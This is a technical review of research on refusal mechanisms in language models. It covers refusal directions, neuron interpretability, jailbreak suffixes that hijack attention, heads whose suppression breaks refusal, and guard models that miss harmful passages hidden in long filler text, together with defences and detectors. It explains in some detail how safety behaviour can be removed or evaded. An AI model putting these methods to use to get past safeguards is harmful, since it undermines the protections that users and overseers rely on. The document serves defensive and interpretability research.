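Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were too vague, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions were therefore related but clearly different, since identical directions have a similarity of 1 and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity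 near 0.

Adding any of the directions made models refuse, and the main difference was how they refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. However, at the strengths reported for the main comparison, the models usually refused nearly everything, including harmless prompts. Almost every direction therefore scored close to 100%, which would make them look alike even if they differed.

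Removing the directions told them apart. The researchers measured how many harmful prompts that a model had refused it would stop refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most of the individual directions are therefore sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it. The mixture, which is also a single direction, worked much better, and geometry may partly explain why. If 11 directions all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 to each, so removing the average takes away more of each direction than removing one of the others would.

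This undermines Arditi and colleagues' original result less than the title *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* suggests, because one direction can still control most refusals if researchers calculate it from a varied set of prompts. But showing that adding a direction causes refusal does not establish that it is *the* refusal direction.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyse the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Some refusal features recurred across most of the 11 kinds, while others were specific to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. The shared features would explain why the directions are partly aligned and why all of them can trigger refusal. Steering with ten refusal features had a similar effect,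 while steering with random features had much less.

### Whether neurons are the right unit

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed to mix too many unrelated concepts to study. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that were generally true, a "safety neuron" would also have several unrelated functions, and training it would disturb all of them.

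In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Seemingly arbitrary mixtures are often concepts that branched out during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

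Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the minimum activation that counts and on how jobs are divided. For example, "harmful requests" could be treated as one job or as twenty.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the token "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

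A third argument is that neurons are sparse, meaning that a model uses only a few of them at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, which would remove one reason for training a separate autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe.

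inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures in that companion paper all come from one model. In that model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts chosen for each token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold, so larger models still give researchers far more neurons to examine. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the concern that such results depend on the prompts used. This is quite relevant to refusal, where the prompts of most interest are unusual ones written to make the model fail.

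Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, this doesn't rescue the inference from a ranked list to a unique mechanism. A neuron can have one clear job and share it with a thousand others. Nor do neurons and directions compete as explanations. If $r$ is the refusal direction, MLP neurons together move the residual stream along it by

$$\sum_n a_n\,(r \cdot w_n),$$

where $a_n$ is a neuron's activation and $w_n$ the vector it adds. This is a single number made up of hundreds of thousands of terms, and many different subsets can change it by the same amount. One team can truthfully report a simple direction while another reports thousands of interchangeable neurons.

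A direction is easy to add or remove, but developers can't use it to identify which weights to train. They can do this with neurons and rows, which already exist in the model, whereas learned features require training a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole models down into components and towards nearer-term safety work.

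Readable neurons could still help researchers interpret the low overlap between LRP and IG. Researchers could check whether the neurons on the two lists respond to the same prompts and add similar vectors, and whether disabling one list changes the effect of disabling the other. If the lists contain different members of one large group of neurons with the same function, a developer could train either list and expect similar results. If their functions differ, what the model learns would depend on the method used to select the neurons.

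## Attention slipping during jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request in the prompt and only add text around it. The model refuses the request when it appears alone but complies when the text is added, so the text must change how the network processes the request. This may happen because the attention heads at the position where the reply begins stop attending to the request.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured whether a model pays less attention to the harmful request as a jailbreak prompt becomes effective. They call this fall "attention slipping" and argue that it lets jailbreaks succeed. They have good evidence that attention falls, but much weaker evidence that the fall causes the model to comply.

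### How far attention falls

For head $h$ in layer $l$, the researchers add up the attention weights that the last token of the prompt, at position $n$, gives to the tokens of the harmful request $R$:

$$p^{(l,h)} = \sum_{i \in R} A^{(l,h)}_{n,i}.$$

They do this once with the added text and once without it, and call the ratio the attention rate:

$$\mathrm{AR}^{(l,h)} = \frac{p^{(l,h)}_{\text{with added text}}}{p^{(l,h)}_{\text{without added text}}}.$$

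Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to a request sent on its own. Adding sixty tokens of filler lowers this to 0.32, so the attention rate is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8. Adding a successful jailbreak of the same length instead lowers it to 0.12, so the rate is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3.

The softmax shows how large that second drop is. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the original tokens, and $E$ the same sum for the added ones. If the original scores stay the same, the attention rate is $Z/(Z+E)$. A rate of 0.8 means that $E$ is a quarter of $Z$, and a rate of 0.3 means that $E$ is 2.3 times $Z$. The jailbreak text therefore pulls about nine times as hard as the filler. (In practice the original scores change a little too, because the added text alters the last token's query vector.)

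Hu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They started with jailbreaks that use an optimised suffix, and compared the attention rates at the beginning and end of the optimisation. In Gemma-2-9B, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The rate also fell in the other three models.

The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Dilution, in which harmful text loses attention as it becomes a smaller share of a long input, could explain at most the initial drop from 1 to 0.8.

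The team then studied two other kinds of jailbreak, automatically refined templates and prompts that contain many example conversations. These don't come with a series of steps from failure to success, so the researchers created one by taking finished jailbreaks and replacing between 12.5% and 100% of the added text with the placeholder "x". The more of the original text they kept, the lower the attention rate was and the more often the model complied.

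A row of x's is a weak comparison, though, because almost any meaningful text probably attracts more attention. A harmless paragraph of the same length would have been better. If that paragraph also lowered the rate to 0.3 and the model still refused, attention slipping would look more like a side effect of adding text than the reason jailbreaks work.

### Blocking attention to the added text

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) included controls of this sort. It came out a month before Hu and colleagues' paper and covers only optimised suffixes, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

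They measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention layer's output, because a head can attend strongly to a token and still copy little from it. If $y_i$ is the vector that the layer's heads together copy from token $i$ to the last position, and $y$ is the sum of these vectors, the dominance score of a stretch of text $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in S} y_i,\; y \big\rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

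The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. A part can have a negative score if it counteracts the rest.

The researchers added different suffixes to 30 harmful requests, including random characters or words, irrelevant sentences, and instructions about style. In the upper half of the network, optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind, while the request's contribution almost disappeared. Adding just any text is therefore not enough to produce this effect. Handwritten jailbreak instructions also had a weaker effect than optimised suffixes, which suggests that an effect this strong may be specific to one kind of jailbreak.

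To test for a causal effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the marker tokens at the end of the prompt from attending to the suffix. The model then consistently refused. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made it refuse. Even when the researchers forced the model to begin its reply as if complying, blocking the marker tokens' attention to the suffix stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

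This is strong evidence that the suffix works through those few marker tokens. It doesn't show that the suffix works by taking attention away from the request, because blocking the suffix changes two things at once. The heads no longer copy anything from the suffix, and since their attention weights must still sum to 1, the request and the other remaining tokens get more attention.

A defence in the same paper comes closer to separating the two. It takes the largest 1% of attention weights from the marker tokens to the user's text and cuts what the heads copy there to a tenth, without giving the lost weight to other tokens. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma-2-2B, to 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one point. Weakening what the heads copy from the suffix therefore seems to be enough in many cases, even if the request gets no extra attention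 weight. (Its relative share of the layer's output does rise.)

The model can still refuse when a suffix dominates strongly. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was highest. The same trend appeared among prompts that the model had refused.

*Feint and Attack* also reports a close link between attention to sensitive words and whether a jailbreak succeeds. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when jailbreaks succeeded, reasoning models attended less to harmful words in the prompt and more to those in their own reasoning.

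### Attention Sharpening

If jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request, a defence could try to bring it back. Hu and colleagues' defence, Attention Sharpening, changes the temperature of the softmax, a number $T$ that divides every score before the softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij}(T) = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/T)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring tokens get even more of the attention. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, halving the temperature raises the top token's weight from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the other two to 0.12 and 0.02. Attention Sharpening applies this to the prompt's tokens in every head and keeps the total attention to the prompt the same. It needs no training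 and no extra runs of the model.

The researchers compared it with two defences that alter the prompt. Token Highlighter, their own earlier method, weakens the vectors of the tokens that seem most important to the jailbreak. SmoothLLM makes 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's replies. The win rate below is the share of 805 ordinary prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to one from an older OpenAI model. All figures are averages over the four models.

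| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Attention Sharpening stopped about half of the jailbreaks and made the replies slightly worse, roughly the same result as Token Highlighter. SmoothLLM stopped more jailbreaks but made the replies much worse. With sharpening, the attack success rate varied a lot between models, from 28% in Gemma-2-9B to 75% in Mistral-7B.

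The first row shows 100% because the test used only prompts that had already succeeded without a defence. The models' outputs are partly random, so some of these prompts might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. Hu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. The win rate comes from ordinary prompts, so it wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions about dangerous-sounding topics.

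Because a defence that works against existing jailbreaks can fail once attackers adapt to it, the team optimised new suffixes with sharpening switched on. The average success rate of these attacks was 42% without sharpening, 34% at $T = 0.4$ and 23% at $T = 0.2$. About two thirds of the improvement came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 63% to 11%. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. The test covered only one kind of jailbreak, and the lowest temperatures also reduced the quality of ordinary replies.

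### Why sharpening might work

Sharpening stops jailbreaks, which would support the causal claim if it worked by returning attention to the request. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening might instead fix attention on the jailbreak text, so that the network no longer attends to the request and produces text that doesn't answer it.

Which of these happens in a given head depends on which tokens already have the highest scores. Suppose a head divides its attention between one request token with a score of 1 and one token of added text with a score of 2. The request gets 0.27 of the attention at $T = 1$ but only 0.08 at $T = 0.4$, so sharpening makes the slipping worse. If the scores were swapped, the request's share would rise from 0.73 to 0.92. By the time a jailbreak succeeds, the added text has drawn most of the attention in many heads, so the first case may be quite common.

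The researchers could have checked this by measuring the attention rate with sharpening switched on, but they report only attack success and win rates for this defence. They found that stronger settings of Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM raised the attention rate and lowered attack success. However, both defences damage the jailbreak text, which would make it less effective whether or not attention to the request matters.

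Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence weakens the strongest attention links, while sharpening strengthens them, yet both reduced attack success on optimised suffixes. This makes the simple explanation of why sharpening works harder to believe, because if a suffix already holds the largest weights, sharpening should increase its share. The two tests aren't equivalent, since they used different models and prompts, but they suggest that sharpening stops some jailbreaks by disrupting them.

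### Changing only selected heads

Attention Sharpening treats every head alike, whereas *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) changes only the heads that seem sensitive to jailbreaks. To find them, the method compares how much attention each head gives, per token, to the core request and to the added text, both in jailbreaks that the model resisted and in jailbreaks that succeeded. It selects the heads in which this balance differs most between the two groups. When a new prompt arrives, a language model picks out the words that express the core request, and the method then raises attention to those words in the selected heads.

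Averaged over five kinds of jailbreak, attack success measured by matching refusal phrases fell from 46.0% to 1.2% in Llama 2 and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna. The falls were similar when a model judged the responses, from 31.8% to 0.8% and from 61.6% to 2.2%. This result supports the causal claim better than sharpening does, because the method deliberately directs the extra attention to the request. However, part of the fall may come from the first step, because finding the harmful request inside a jailbreak already undoes much of the disguise.

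In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that changing some heads works better than changing all of them. Their method strengthens or weakens the output of selected heads without changing the attention weights, and it learns which heads to scale and by how much at the same time. Rejection of harmful prompts peaked when the method scaled 20% to 30% of the heads, and declined as it scaled more. With only 30 training examples, OpenChat-3.5 went from rejecting 43% of harmful prompts to rejecting 92%, while over-refusal rose only from 4.0% to 4.4%. Llama-3.1's rejection rate rose from 87% to almost 100%, but its over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 13.2%.

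Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TERM* that some harmful prompts concentrate attention, while harmless ones can naturally spread it widely, so concentrated attention is not in itself a sign of safety. Their defence therefore compares attention during the reply with a baseline from the same prompt.

### Heads that jailbreaks suppress

A median over all heads can hide large differences between them, and it gives heads unrelated to refusal the same weight as heads that matter a great deal. Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined the heads separately in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, an ICML paper. They started with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts and kept those that succeeded where the model had refused the plain request. This left 176 pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

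They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it back through the weights of earlier heads, to find out what each head would have to add to strengthen it. A head's score is the extent to which its output at the end of the prompt points that way. The researchers then compared the distributions of these scores for different kinds of prompt, using the overlap coefficient

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx,$$

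which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap at all. They kept the heads for which harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5, and sorted them by how successful jailbreaks changed their scores:

| Type of head | Score under a successful jailbreak | Llama-3-8B (416 heads analysed) | Llama-2-7B (480 heads analysed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-salient | Similar | 80 | 43 |
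| Adversarially compromised | Lower | 21 | 20 |
| Safety-aligned | Higher | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. Raising the classification cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 at least doubles the number of compromised and safety-aligned heads in both models.

To test whether the compromised heads matter, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised compliance from about zero to 95% in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Llama-2-7B, while changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%, respectively. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to break refusal in these models, but the researchers don't claim that real jailbreaks work only this way. They also don't report matching the random heads to the compromised ones by depth, which would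 have been a stricter control.

The larger Llama-3-70B was less fragile. Changing eight heads hardly affected it, and compliance reached 95% only after the researchers changed about 40. This result fits Frank's finding that single heads tend to matter less in larger models, but it rests on just 40 successful jailbreaks and 50 test requests.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports a similar pattern in Llama 2. Jailbreaks reduced the combined influence of the eight heads most critical to safety for each prompt, and different kinds of jailbreak weakened different heads. A defence that protects a fixed list of heads might therefore miss some kinds of jailbreak.

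### How much of the harm signal survives

In Yin and colleagues' measurements, successful jailbreaks substantially weakened the network's safety signal but left much of it intact. In Llama-2-7B, the signal's average strength across heads in the middle layers fell 44%, from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 for successful jailbreaks. In Llama-3-8B it fell 28%. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that jailbreaks bypass the safety signals without erasing them.

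Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced the signal by a further 18% in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-3-8B, so most of what remains must come from elsewhere.

It's also unclear whether these heads are still responding to the harmful request. The researchers split each head's score into one part from the request's own words and another from the jailbreak text. The request contributed almost nothing in either type of head, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The jailbreak text contributed about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned ones. The safety-aligned heads may be reacting mainly to the jailbreak text. That would still be useful for detecting jailbreaks, but it isn't the same as recognising that the request is harmful.

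The sorting rule produces part of this contrast, because it groups heads by whether their scores fell or rose. The more informative result is that the added text, not the request, accounts for the difference.

### Whether both accounts can hold

Attention slipping is compatible with the suppression of particular heads, because a head's output depends both on where it attends and on what it copies from there. Hu and colleagues measured where heads attend, while Yin and colleagues' scores combine both factors. Jailbreak text could draw attention away from the request in most heads, then push some heads away from refusal and others towards it. The request's words contribute almost nothing in both types of head, as we would expect if attention had slipped away from them.

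But slipping alone can't explain the compromised heads. If a head attended only to the request and then shifted all its attention to neutral text, its score should return to about zero, the level for harmless prompts. A contribution of −1.5 means that the jailbreak text pushes the head below that level. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results also suggest this, since weakening what the heads copied from the suffix was often enough to restore refusal.

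Attention slipping therefore seems to be a common symptom of jailbreaks and probably part of the cause of some. Researchers could test this by calculating the attention rate separately for compromised and safety-aligned heads. If both groups lose the same amount of attention to the request, the loss can't explain why some heads fail and others don't. A more direct test would restore attention to the request without changing what the heads copy from the added text.

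The explanation may also vary with the kind of jailbreak. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that models often fail to recognise the harm at all when a prompt disguises the request as an innocent task.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the remaining signal

A harm signal that persists during a jailbreak is useful even if the model doesn't act on it, because separate software can read it and block the prompt. Yin and colleagues built a detector that does this in a single run of the model. It selects components whose activity differs clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, averages the strongest readings, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers call it training-free, though they still need labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold.

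The detector was tested on ten sets of prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and scored with macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and is 1 for a perfect detector. Using activations from Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.888, slightly above the dedicated guard models WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877). Treating the model's own refusals as the detector gave 0.797. The gain over refusals was much larger in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, from 0.470 to 0.853. With Llama-2-7B, the detector scored only 0.752.

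It also flags many harmless prompts. The Llama-3-8B version wrongly flagged 58% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, though this is an improvement on the model itself, which refused 67%.

The detector's success provides little evidence about the 17 safety-aligned heads in particular, because in Llama-3-8B the detector averages the 875 strongest readings from 1,055 selected components. As in Chen and colleagues' classifier experiment, information about harm is available in much of the network. Here it is available even during a successful jailbreak, although there are far fewer heads whose suppression breaks refusal.

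## Harmful content in long contexts

A harmful passage can lose attention even if nobody has added text to divert it. When a user pastes in a 60-page report that contains one paragraph of instructions for credit-card fraud, the model divides its attention weights between that paragraph and the rest of the report. In attention slipping, a few dozen added tokens draw attention away because they score very highly, whereas in this kind of dilution each added token scores low but there are tens of thousands of them.

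The best evidence on dilution comes from guard models, the classifiers that screen prompts and replies. Developers train and test them almost entirely on short texts, but the texts they screen keep getting longer. Assistants and agents behave less predictably in long contexts, and dilution explains only part of their failures.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose an input has $N$ tokens, $n$ of them harmful, and an attention head scores every harmful token $\Delta$ higher than every other token. At softmax temperature $T$, the setting that Attention Sharpening lowers, the harmful tokens' share of the head's attention is

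$$\frac{n\,e^{\Delta/T}}{n\,e^{\Delta/T} + (N-n)}.$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 harmful tokens each have an attention score 2 higher than the harmless tokens. At normal temperature, each harmful token gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much attention as a harmless one.

| Input length | Harmful share, $T = 1$ | Harmful share, $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 83% | 97% |
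| 2,000 tokens | 28% | 74% |
| 32,000 tokens | 2.3% | 15% |

The attention head's bias toward harmful tokens is equally strong in the shortest and longest inputs, but at normal temperature, the share of attention on those tokens falls by a factor of 37 from the shortest input to the longest.

The problem also occurs outside safety. According to *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), the same effect causes models to miss the right document in very long inputs. Both that paper and *TabICLv2* (2026), which concerns models for tables, describe a remedy that multiplies every score by $s \log N$, where $s$ is a constant. A harmful token then gets $N^{s\Delta}$ times the weight of a harmless one. If $s\Delta$ is at least 1, this advantage grows at least as fast as the input, and the harmful share no longer shrinks towards zero. However, *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one scaling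 factor can't suit every head, because heads differ in how sharply they need to focus.

### Guard models miss harmful passages in long texts

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how often guard models overlook a harmful passage in a long text. They took short prompts and replies with known labels from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with English Wikipedia text, after discarding every passage that any of a group of guard models had flagged. The finished texts ranged from about 250 to 32,000 words.

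The researchers tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, which gives 15 sets of results. Unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a model flags, fell by 50 points on average between the shortest and longest texts. These six models show how much the fall varied:

| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
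| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

Llama Guard 3 lost nearly half of its recall by 1,000 words, which is only a few pages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost very little before 32,000.

Safe recall, the share of safe texts that a model lets through, changed by only about one point on average and rose in 11 of the 15 cases. Most of the models therefore drifted towards classifying everything as safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports a similar drift in guard models that read retrieved Wikipedia documents along with a query. The documents masked unsafe content and reduced false alarms.

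Four models also began to break their own output format, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted these outputs as wrong answers. At 32,000 words this happened in 40% of WildGuard's outputs, so its score of 0.1% partly reflects formatting errors.

Unsafe recall also fell with filler other than Wikipedia. The average drop across six guard models was 41 points with chat logs, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Models detected harmful prompts better at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle, and this gap grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. The formula for dilution has no term for position, so it can't account for the gap.

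### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless filler to an unsafe passage reduces the harmful share of the text but also makes the text longer, and models can fail on long inputs for other reasons. For example, the input may exceed the length a model can process or include token positions that were rare in training. To separate these effects, Chen, Wu and Hu repeated an unsafe passage to make a second set of texts that were just as long but contained no harmless filler.

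| Text | Unsafe recall, 250 words | Unsafe recall, 32,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in harmless filler | 76% | 25% | −51 points |
| Harmful passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% | −18 points |

Without dilution, recall fell about a third as much, which is good evidence that most of the loss comes from the filler. The control is imperfect because repeating the harmful content keeps its share at 100% but also gives a guard model that misses one copy another chance to detect it. The 18-point drop could therefore understate the effect of length alone.

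### From attention to the verdict

The researchers then measured attention in six of the guard models from the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Most of the lost attention went to the filler, while the template and system prompt lost only a little in most models. In the repeated texts, attention to harmful content rose.

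A three- to fivefold fall is far smaller than the 37-fold fall in the illustration. One likely reason is that many heads single out the passage more strongly. If the score gap were 5 instead of 2, the harmful share would fall from 99% to 32%, or about threefold. Heads also give some of their attention to template tokens regardless of length, so the passage starts with a smaller share. The softmax formula predicts the direction of the change, but no single score gap describes a whole network.

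The team subtracted each model's output score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe" to get a margin, which is positive when the model would flag the text. On unsafe texts, the average margin shrank in all six models as the filler grew. In several models, the margin fell below zero for many of these texts, so they passed as safe. The repeated texts showed no such shift.

Attention, margins and verdicts all decline together as the context gets longer. To check whether these declines are just separate effects of length, Chen, Wu and Hu calculated partial correlations over the 48 combinations of model and length, holding length constant. The correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and verdict, and 0.56 between attention and verdict. The 0.83 is unsurprising because the sign of the margin largely determines the verdict. The 0.65 is more informative, but other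 differences between the six models could contribute to it. The researchers say the result is consistent with a causal chain but doesn't prove one.

### The heads that find the passage

Attention to the harmful passage is concentrated in a few heads. The top 5% of heads supplied 28% to 52% of it, depending on the model. To find heads that reliably pick out the passage, the researchers divided each head's attention per harmful token by its attention per filler token, and ranked heads by how high this ratio stayed across all eight lengths. They call the top 5% "guard-specialised retrieval heads". Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way up the network.

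Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened abilities that the models already had. The ranking of heads by attention to the passage was similar in each guard model and the general model it was built from, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at 32,000 words. The top heads' share of that attention was 8 to 20 points larger in the guard models. However, the two sets of top heads overlapped by only 9% in YuFeng-XGuard and 13% in Llama Guard 3, and never by more than 47%. Fine-tuning therefore changed which heads mattered most, at least in some models.

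Two interventions at 8,000 to 32,000 words tested whether lost attention causes the failures:

| Intervention | Unsafe recall, or change in it |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| Show only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| Show only an equal amount of filler | 24.0% |
| Multiply attention to the passage by 2 in the retrieval heads | +1.5 points |
| Multiply it by 4 | +3.8 points |
| Multiply it by 8 | +6.4 points |
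| Do the same in random heads | −0.3 to −0.1 points |

Hiding the filler brought recall most of the way back to the roughly 79% these models average at 250 words. With the harmful passage hidden (third row), the models still flagged 24% of the texts, so some of the correct verdicts in the first row may not have depended on the passage.

Amplifying the retrieval heads helped all six models, but even the largest increase recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did. The heads clearly contribute to detection but don't account for most of the loss. The intervention changed attention only from the final token, so it would not recover any information about harm that the filler had already obscured at earlier positions. The random heads are also a fairly easy comparison, because most of them attend so little to the passage that their attention to it stays low even when multiplied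 by eight. Heads that attend to the passage about as much as the retrieval heads do, but with lower selectivity, would have been a stricter control.

### Splitting the text or sharpening the heads

The experiments suggest two ways to improve a guard model without retraining it. Chunking splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and flags the whole text if any piece is unsafe. Head sharpening lowers the softmax temperature in the retrieval heads only. It needs no label marking the harmful passage, because these heads already attend more to that passage.

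Chen, Wu and Hu chose the settings for each guard model according to the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. They kept the original verdict whenever the model had already flagged the text. F1 in the table combines precision and recall on unsafe texts, and 100 is perfect. The scores and false alarms are averages over six guard models on test passages that the researchers had not used to choose the settings.

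| Method | F1 | Safe texts wrongly flagged | Tokens processed at 32,000 words, compared with one normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1.0 |
| Chunking | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9 |
| Head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8 |

Across five benchmarks, chunking raised the average detection score by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. Most of the gain came from the weaker models. Both Nemotron Guard models gained about 40 points from chunking, while PolyGuard, which already handles long texts well, gained nothing. Choosing settings by length and text type added little, since a single fixed chunking setting for each model gave 20.4 of the 21.8 points.

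Chunking causes more false alarms because every extra piece is another chance for the guard model to make a mistake. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, each independently, it will flag a harmless text of 64 pieces $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$ of the time. In the experiment, the false alarm rate on 32,000-word texts reached 35% with 512-word pieces and 75% with 64-word pieces. The rate could be even higher on ordinary documents, because the researchers had already removed filler that guard models flagged.

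Sharpening causes fewer false alarms than chunking but helps less with the longest texts. At 32,000 words, the original F1 was 40. The best sharpening setting raised it to 56, and the best chunking setting raised it to 78. Sharpening's smaller gain fits the illustration, where halving the temperature still left the harmful tokens with only 15% of the attention.

### Assistants asked to find harmful sentences

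Evidence from guard models doesn't automatically apply to assistants. A guard model only has to classify a text, while an assistant has to respond to a request, and a harmful sentence somewhere in a long document is not always a reason to refuse. For instance, a user might want a summary of a forum thread that contains insults.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested whether ordinary chat models notice harmful sentences among many harmless ones when asked to look for them. They gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. The main tests used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. In the dilution test, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones.

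Both recall and precision fell as the lists grew. The fall in recall is better evidence of dilution, because precision would fall even without dilution. Each added harmless sentence is another the model can wrongly flag.

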